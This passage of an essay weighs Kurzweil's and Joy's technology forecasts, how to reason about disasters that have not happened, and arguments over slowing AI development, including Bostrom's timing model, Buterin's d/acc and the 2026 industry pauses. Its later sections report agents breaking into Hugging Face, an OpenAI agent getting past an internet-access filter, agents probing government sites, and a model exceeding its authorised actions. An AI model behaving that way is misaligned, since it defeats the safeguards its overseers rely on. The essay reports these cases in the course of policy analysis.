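| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The second group's result is less reliable because its members could choose which statements to mark. The figures for 2019 come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, which reports that 52 per cent of the marks were plain "false".

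Kurzweil counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if it would come true within a few years. The volunteers also allowed two extra years for his 2009 predictions, so lateness explains little of the gap between his score and theirs. Most of the gap probably comes from how he interprets his own wording. For example, he predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct because people carry phones in their pockets and clip music players to their sleeves.

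In *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie says most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. He was wrong if he meant that they would vanish from sight, and if he meant only that phones and other small devices would do much of their work, Rennie points out that many people in the audience already had such devices in their pockets. Rennie also reports that earlier in 2010 Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions and put 102 of them, or 94 per cent, in his top two categories.

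The volunteers' totals also depend on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong treated this as two statements, and one volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half credit for predicting that local roads would not change. A different list and a different judge can produce a far worse result. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found that 7 per cent had come true.

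A score of 42 per cent is respectable, because many of the predictions were specific and random guessing would have got very few of them right. The drop to 24 per cent for 2019 is more worrying for forecasts that reach to 2045. Even the price of computing, the trend Kurzweil knows best, fell more slowly than he expected. He had predicted that by 2019 a computer costing several thousand dollars would make 20 million billion calculations a second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with a desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and made about 11 trillion. The predicted speed was about 1,800 times higher, a gap of nearly 11 doublings, which would take more than 14 years to close at one doubling every 16 months. Graphics chips gave better value than this desktop, so the true delay was shorter.

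### Was he worse on danger than on technology?

These totals combine all subjects, from musical instruments to war. If Kurzweil underweights danger, we might expect his predictions about war, crime, disease and social conflict to be less accurate than the rest. Here are nine of his predictions for 2009 on those subjects, with verdicts on the volunteers' scale. Another judge could reasonably disagree with two or three of the verdicts.

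| Prediction for 2009 | What had happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wars between nations are rare, and most conflicts are between nations and smaller bands of terrorists | The United States was mainly fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan | True |
| People are generally far from the scene of battle | About 300 American soldiers died in Afghanistan that year | False |
| Intelligent unmanned aircraft dominate warfare | The US had about 5,500 drones, but people flew the main armed ones by remote control and ground troops did most of the fighting | Weakly false |
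| Many of these flying weapons are the size of small birds, or smaller | The small drone in wide use had a wingspan of 4.5 feet and carried cameras, not weapons | False |
| The Pentagon's main concern is the security of its computers | Officials called it a priority while fighting two wars | Weakly false |
| Engineered germs are the greatest threat to national security | No such attack had occurred, and officials also feared nuclear terrorism | Undecided |
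| A movement against technology is growing | Many Europeans opposed genetically modified crops, but few people campaigned against the loss of jobs to machines | Weakly true |
| Welfare and general affluence keep the underclass politically quiet | Violent crime per person in the US fell 39 per cent from 2000 to 2009, though crime is a poor measure of political discontent | Weakly true |
| Cancer falls sharply | The death rate fell slowly, and cancer was still the second most common cause of death in the US | Weakly false |

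Three of the nine, or 33 per cent, are true or weakly true, compared with 42 per cent for the whole list. This sample is far too small to show that he did worse on danger. One more favourable verdict would raise his score to 44 per cent. Even if we treat the nine as a random sample, three out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent.

Kurzweil's own grading of his predictions is also inconclusive. He put all seven of his predictions about warfare and eight of the nine about politics and society in his top two categories, a combined 94 per cent compared with 86 per cent for all his predictions. But he rated three of the seven on warfare only "essentially correct", conceding that military technology had arrived later than he expected.

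Four of the five failures in the table are about military technology or how much it would matter: drones, tiny flying weapons, soldiers far from the battle, and computer security. He was right about who would fight whom. The marks for 2019 show a similar pattern. Every volunteer who marked them agreed that five of the 105 statements were false, and these were about convincing virtual experiences, including telephone calls in which a person seems to be physically present. The statement with the best average mark was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which is much easier to predict than a new technology because it only requires an old problem to continue.

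Kurzweil's evidence that germs were the greatest threat is weak. He cites a survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which the top priority was securing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the former Soviet Union. Two pages earlier, he cites the White House, which called nuclear materials in the hands of terrorists "an unprecedented threat". A prediction about which threat is greatest is also nearly impossible to check, because people can disagree about it whatever happens.

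Scoring a list of predictions also can't show what the forecaster left out, or how much each prediction mattered. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil expected the American economy to grow continuously until 2019. The 2008 financial crisis, in which many people lost their homes, therefore counts as one error, while his predictions that musicians would play along with computers and that people would compose with them count as two successes. A forecaster who made no prediction about the economy would lose no marks for missing the crisis.

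A disaster can improve a forecaster's score. Kurzweil expected most teaching to be remote by 2019. That was false in 2019 but much closer to the truth in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* objected that the closures would not have made the prediction a success, because Kurzweil had described normal life, not an emergency.

### The Turing test by 2029, and longer lives by 2011

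The prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is still open, with a little over three years left. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires the machine to fool at least two of three judges, each of whom questions it and three people for two hours apiece. Nobody appears to have held this test with a current model. Altman and Clark said that the singularity had begun, but neither was reporting the result of a Turing test. Others say that even the strongest current models are not AGI.

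Much of this dispute is about definitions. A model may be better at mathematics than nearly everyone and still be unable to run a small office for a month without help. It might also pass Kurzweil's test without being able to do some ordinary jobs.

Kurzweil deserves some credit for the date he predicted. In 2010 IEEE Spectrum reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the date highly unrealistic, and few people could say so with the same confidence now. He predicted the method less well, since engineers built language models without first working out how the brain works.

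Kurzweil's predictions about longer life have done much worse. In a 2001 essay quoted by Luu, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. If that happened and continued, a person's expected remaining life would grow as they aged. It had not happened by 2011, and by 2016 he was giving the date as 2029, 18 years after his original deadline.

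Luu found that the starting figure was wrong as well. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up as fewer people there died young, so it is weak evidence of how long people can live with good medical care. Kurzweil had also predicted life spans of over a hundred by 2019, but American life expectancy that year was 78.9 years.

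Adam Becker (2025), in his chapter "Machines of Loving Grace", describes Kurzweil as promising a world without poverty, disease or want after the singularity. Nobody can test that promise before 2045. The earlier predictions about health are the closest test we have, and they failed by a wide margin. Kurzweil could answer that truly intelligent machines will speed up medicine in a way that earlier computers could not, and he may be right. But if the machines arrive on time and the cures don't, people will face the dangers well before they receive most of the benefits.

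### Joy's warnings after 26 years

No panel seems to have graded the forecasts in Joy's 2000 essay, and he gave fewer dates than Kurzweil. He gave 2030 as the date for sufficient computing power, and he thought that within 20 years engineers would quite likely make the breakthrough needed for assemblers, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule. He gave no date for an engineered plague.

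| What Joy expected or feared | Date | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | 2030 | Roughly on course |
| Robots as intelligent as people | Possible by 2030 | Open |
| The breakthrough that makes assemblers possible | About 2020 | Has not occurred |
| Tiny self-copying machines that escape and damage the living world | None | Has not occurred |
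| Scientists able to make dangerous germs in a laboratory | None | Has occurred |
| Mass death from an engineered germ | None | No established case |

The first row follows from Kurzweil's figures. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or 27 years at one doubling every 16 months, though his figures are for computing per dollar, not the power of a typical home computer.

Joy was right about what laboratories would be able to do. In 2002 researchers in New York built a working poliovirus using its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. In 2005 others reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Joy and Kurzweil did not want published. These were skilled scientists, so their success doesn't show that anyone with the knowledge could do the same, as Joy expected.

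The closest case so far to the attacker Joy imagined was in 2001, the year after his essay. Somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory who worked on defences against anthrax. If so, he had the expertise that Joy feared, and access to a dangerous germ. But anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and this strain was not engineered. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, but even an accident would differ from the deliberate attack in *The White Plague*.

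Joy's warning about nanotechnology, which relied on Drexler, has been his least accurate so far. In 1986 Drexler used the term "gray goo" for self-copying machines that could consume the living world, but by 2004 he was saying he wished he had never used it. He and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that a molecular factory could work without any parts that could copy themselves in the wild, so runaway copying would require deliberate and difficult engineering. Their argument is a good reason to worry less about accidents, but it does not rule out a weapon, and Joy had worried about both.

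Joy should be judged as strictly as Kurzweil. Joy's defenders may say that assemblers are only late, but Kurzweil says the same when he calls a failed prediction "essentially correct". They can better defend Joy's undated fears, which were warnings about what might happen rather than forecasts. A warning can also lead people to prevent the event it describes. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, and people still disagree about whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked. But anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can say the warning helped prevent it, so this defence needs evidence that somebody took a precaution and that it made a difference.

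### Disasters that have not happened

It is tempting to conclude from 26 years without an engineered plague that the risk was always low. Suppose that there are three possible values for the yearly risk, and that we compare how likely each makes a quiet record:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 26 years without a disaster |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 2% | 59% |
| 10% | 6% |

1. Somebody who began by thinking 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent equally likely should now be about 94 per cent confident of the lower figure, because 0.97 is about 15 times as large as 0.06.
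2. Somebody who was equally divided between 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent should be only about 62 per cent confident of the lower one.
3. Yet the difference between those two figures is enormous. Over the next 50 years, they imply a total risk of 5 per cent and 64 per cent respectively.

The absence of such a plague so far is therefore good evidence against predictions that one would come almost at once, but weak evidence against fears that one will come at some point this century.

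Even this calculation is too generous to the optimists, because it treats all 26 years as alike. If no small group could have made such a germ in 2005, the lack of an attack that year is no evidence about the risk in years when one could. If the ability became available only two years ago, the chance of no attack since then is 96 per cent with a yearly risk of 2 per cent, and 99.8 per cent with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. Two years without an attack would therefore hardly help us choose between these estimates, and for superintelligence we have no relevant years at all.

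Warnings of extinction are also hard to judge from history, because anyone looking back belongs to a species that has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. This applies less to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, since many people would be left to record it.

Near misses are usually better evidence than disasters because they are more common. Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. One attempt in a thousand then succeeds. Over 100 attempts, there is about a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, but investigators can expect to see about ten attempts get past the first safeguard and one of those get past the second. They can use these cases to estimate the danger before a disaster happens. The estimate will be too low if one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once.

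Accidents of this kind have happened with dangerous germs, as in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. We can learn more about misalignment from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face than from another year without a catastrophe, because investigators could follow what the agents did and see which safeguards failed.

Incident rates are useful if people also record how many times nothing went wrong. Ten break-ins are alarming in a hundred test runs and much less so in a million. People also need to define clearly what counts as an incident, since a rising total may only mean that companies have started to report more.

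Tests let researchers choose the conditions and repeat them. If a system completes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*. So 300 tests without a failure suggest a rate below 1 per cent, but it takes about 3 million such tests to support a rate below one in a million. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

This standard is demanding but not impossible for software agents, because they can run millions of tests. Researchers studying engineered plagues have to rely on past laboratory accidents and trials of single steps, such as the one with novices.

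## If the dangers are real, should development slow down?

Joy and Kurzweil agreed about much of the danger but not about the remedy. Similarly, two people who both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent can disagree about whether to slow development. One may think a slowdown would lower the risk, while the other expects somebody less careful to take over the work, or thinks too many people would die waiting for cures.

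### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, even though this meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions. As Joy explains it, the United States realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but terrorists and hostile states could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

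The ban on biological weapons is only a partly encouraging precedent. The United States gave up very little, because it kept its nuclear missiles and continued biological research. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly went on developing the weapons it banned.

Joy knew that checking compliance would be harder for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can detect radioactivity, and they can usually tell a power station from a bomb factory, but a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make germs. He expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, in which companies would lose some of their secrets and everyone would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

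Joy thought the world had to act early. The physicists who built the atomic bomb carried on after Germany, the enemy they had feared, surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, argued for continuing so that the United Nations would know about atomic weapons before it began work. Joy suspected that they really continued because the first test was so close and the project had momentum. If he is right, people will find it hardest to stop when they have almost succeeded.

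### The replies of Kurzweil and More

Kurzweil objects that the benefits and dangers come from the same knowledge. He quotes Kaczynski, at first without naming him, as he did in the book that alarmed Joy. Kaczynski says that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and throw away the bad, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and other fields. Kurzweil agrees that the parts can't be separated but rejects Kaczynski's conclusion. He asks whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology.

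He also argues that a ban on a whole field would drive the work underground, leaving terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. The argument is strong for work on germs, because a small laboratory is easy to hide. It is weaker for the most advanced AI, which companies train in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, but it gets stronger as computing becomes cheaper. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, computing that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a million in 13 years, and far more people could afford to break a ban.

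In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), Kurzweil adds that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but it is not an objection to an agreement that everyone will stop.

His opponent in that exchange, Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also rejected relinquishment. Dertouzos thought people could not predict the consequences of technologies well enough to know which ones to give up. He added that the ratio of good to evil uses matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same over time. Even if he is right about the ratio, better tools let each evil person do more harm.

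In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More says that six billion people will never agree to give up technologies that offer them medical, material and military advantages. If only responsible people stop, he argues, they will have disarmed unilaterally. He therefore wants open societies to develop the technologies faster, along with defences against them.

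More compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because believers give up little and may gain an eternity in heaven. Relinquishment would also be a good bet if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and people gave up very little for it. More thinks it has almost no chance of working worldwide and would require an enormous sacrifice. He describes ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people ignore because it happens one person at a time.

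More adds that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he values knowledge and progress above mere survival. No estimate of the risk could settle a disagreement about those values. But few people would knowingly accept a higher chance of extinction for unrestricted research, so his case is more persuasive when it appeals to the needs of the sick.

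### Giving up only the worst capabilities

Kurzweil calls his narrower remedy fine-grained relinquishment. His rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild comes from a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. He would also keep the copying instructions on a central server, following a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. A machine outside the server's reach could not multiply, but a hospital could still use such machines to repair tissue, so the design would sacrifice very few of the benefits. Kurzweil hoped that engineers would eventually replace the DNA in living cells with a similar system, which would extend the protection to biotechnology. Drexler's own safeguard was to design machines that soon stop working without some ingredient that is rare in nature.

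These designs protect people from accidents much better than from malice. Someone who wants a machine to multiply out of control will give it the plan. More also concedes that less cautious developers will ignore the guidelines. The server is an obvious target too, because anyone who broke into it could control every machine that depends on it.

AI companies have a similar safeguard as long as they keep a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) on their own computers. A rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would therefore be a form of fine-grained relinquishment, but it would not address misalignment inside the company that built the model.

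### The price of a year's delay

Kurzweil and More are right that waiting costs lives. We can compare that cost with the lives that caution might save.

1. Suppose that superintelligence will either kill everyone or put an end to death as soon as it arrives.
2. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay costs 60 million lives.
3. If researchers use the year to lower the chance of killing everyone by *d*, they save *d* × 8 billion lives on average.
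4. The delay is worthwhile if *d* × 8 billion is more than 60 million, which means that *d* must be more than 0.75 percentage points.

If the risk starts at 10 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if researchers use it to bring the risk down to 9.25 per cent or less, which sounds achievable. If the risk starts at 2 per cent, they have to remove more than a third of it in a year. Below 0.75 per cent, no year's delay can be worthwhile, because there is too little risk to remove. When Andreessen says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, he relies on step 2 and leaves out step 3.

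The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Here each one changes separately, with invented figures:

| Change | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 |
| Superintelligence prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| We count years of life: people it saves gain 10 years each, and people killed in the disaster lose 40 | 0.19 |
| The disaster also prevents 800 billion future lives | 0.007 |
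| The disaster kills only a tenth of humanity | 7.5 |
| During the year there is also a 0.5% chance of another disaster that kills everyone, which superintelligence would have prevented | 1.25 |

Counting years of life makes delay look better because most people who die in a given year are old and have few years left. But if the machines could also make old people young again, a woman of 85 would gain as much as her grandson, and the figure would go back to 0.75. A slow roll-out makes little difference, because even if the cures took 20 years to reach everybody, a year's delay would push back the whole schedule and still lead to about a year's worth of extra deaths.

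Nobody knows how much risk a year of work would remove. For a rough guide, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity with rapid progress, and 2 per cent with slow progress. A cut of 8 percentage points would justify nearly 11 years of delay if the disaster killed everyone, but only about one year if it killed a tenth. The panel may also have thought slow progress safer mainly because the machines would remain less capable, which would delay the cures too.

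### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done this calculation twice, with nearly opposite results. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he counted everyone who might ever live. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades matters far less than whether humanity has a future at all. If civilisation could last a billion years, all equally good, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years, about the figure he gave.

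Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now and mostly favours speed. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, but could stay as healthy as a 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years with it. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent.

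This startling figure says little about what to do, since nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait if safety work gradually lowers the risk. In his basic model the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and *n* is the much lower rate afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately.

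Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, to match the 40 years that people have left. But that implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. A constant rate that is right over a whole lifetime is too high for the next few years, because most people alive today are not yet old. The last column below uses the same formula with the present death rate of 0.75 per cent.

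| Risk today | Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at the present death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | A tenth | None | 4.8 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9 years | 20 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 20% | A hundredth | None | None |

The longer delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged. The first row is the most important, because a 10 per cent risk is close to what many researchers estimate. A year's work lowers that risk by one percentage point, which is more than the 0.75 needed at the present death rate but less than Bostrom's rate requires. Launching immediately is therefore best in his model, although the actual number of deaths would justify waiting several years.

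When safety work is very slow, an early launch is better in both columns because there is little to gain by waiting. In the extreme case, where waiting achieves nothing and the risk is 95 per cent, launching is still the better choice under the model, because 5 per cent of 1,400 years is 70 years, which is more than 40.

Most people would find that absurd, and Bostrom partly explains why. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. The best delays become longer when he accounts for this reluctance and for people caring less about the distant future. They become shorter if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, or if society gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, because they have the least to lose.

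Bostrom also argues that a pause would be most useful once the machine is ready but before it is fully used. Until the machine exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what they will have in common with it. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help make it safe. He expects this safety work to progress very fast for some weeks or months, then bring diminishing returns. He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the machine quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years.

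Joy's account of the atomic bomb is a warning about this plan, which schedules the pause for when momentum is greatest. Bostrom himself lists many ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it matters. Governments might exempt their armies. Faster chips might accumulate during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. A temporary ban, and the surveillance needed to enforce it, might become permanent.

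In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, though Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to bring them into the subject. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left them for later work. In a preface to the forum version, he adds that this work might never get done and that other important factors would affect the best date. Haggstrom thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a reckless recommendation without having to defend it.

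Haggstrom also points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. A defender of speed could reply that people with terminal cancer have not consented to waiting either. But launching a dangerous machine puts everybody at risk, while waiting leaves people facing a danger that already existed.

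A few company heads and officials may decide when to deploy AGI, and their interests may differ from humanity's. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques may therefore not lower the overall risk if they lead such people to launch sooner.

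### Speeding up the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes changing which technologies advance fastest. Fortune (2023) described his November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology is usually good for humanity but thinks AI could be an exception.

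Buterin calls his approach d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Engineers would prioritize technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and avoid those that work only if one authority controls them. To show how this could work, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air. When a new virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it, and about 60 per cent of them wear a mask or stay at home when the tester alerts them. If filters already limit each infected person to infecting two others, and 60 per cent of people then stop passing the virus on, each case leads to 0.8 new ones and the outbreak dies out.

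Air filters can protect people without anyone having to identify the attacker or give up any research. They also help against ordinary flu, so they are worth buying even if no attack ever comes. Anthropic's decision to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview is partly similar, but Buterin would presumably dislike that a single company chose them.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that defensive technology may not arrive in time. Better air filters and vaccines could make the world much safer over 50 years, but if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, defenders will not be ready, and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. The objection was fair in January 2025 and is stronger now.

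Buterin accepts much of it and suggests two remedies. The first is to make people legally liable for harm done by AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have had to pay if the agents that broke into it had used its computers to cause a catastrophe. The rule would give every company a reason to secure its systems, though it sounds harsh on a victim.

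If liability were not enough, he would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it from working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign an approval each week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so a country could not switch off only its rival's. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 16 months, a cut of that size would be like going back four to nine years.

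The plan's advantage is that developers would lose almost nothing until the bodies used their power. But replacing the hardware that companies already own would take years, so time is a problem for this plan too. Governments would also have to trust the three bodies with an off switch for their own military AI. Buterin himself thinks armies are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and that governments tend to exempt them from safety rules.

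*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises a different problem: Buterin's approach relies on engineers choosing to build only what meets its criteria, and on other people admiring them for it, for generations. Incentives could easily weaken that culture. Governments could help by buying defensive equipment, as they buy vaccines, but this would give them more influence than Buterin wants.

### The slowdowns of 2026

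Several companies slowed down in 2026, though only briefly and on terms they set themselves. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

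By the simple calculation above, if a superintelligence would end all deaths, delaying it by two weeks would mean about 2.3 million more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of the superintelligence killing everyone by 0.03 percentage points. But a pause at one company may not delay superintelligence at all, because its rivals would keep working.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of their progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is going too fast, but they don't slow it down. The coordination Amodei proposed would slow development, but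 no company can carry it out alone.

OpenAI soon paused some of its development again. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September, during training, one of the company's agents got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI ended that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

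OpenAI gave up its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This resembles a kind of pause Bostrom finds relatively attractive, in which a leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra care. Such a pause needs no new law and ends when a competitor catches up. But he warned that the leads were only a few months long. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first.

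On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. These measures could help a company notice a danger sooner, but they do not limit how fast it may develop AI. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

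Trump had said a few days before the signing that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company that delays its own product can choose when to end the delay, whereas under a common rule it might have to wait for others. Trump's opposition is the larger obstacle, because companies would probably need a government to enforce a joint slowdown longer than the leader could risk alone. On 9 September, OpenAI had itself asked for mandatory national safety rules.
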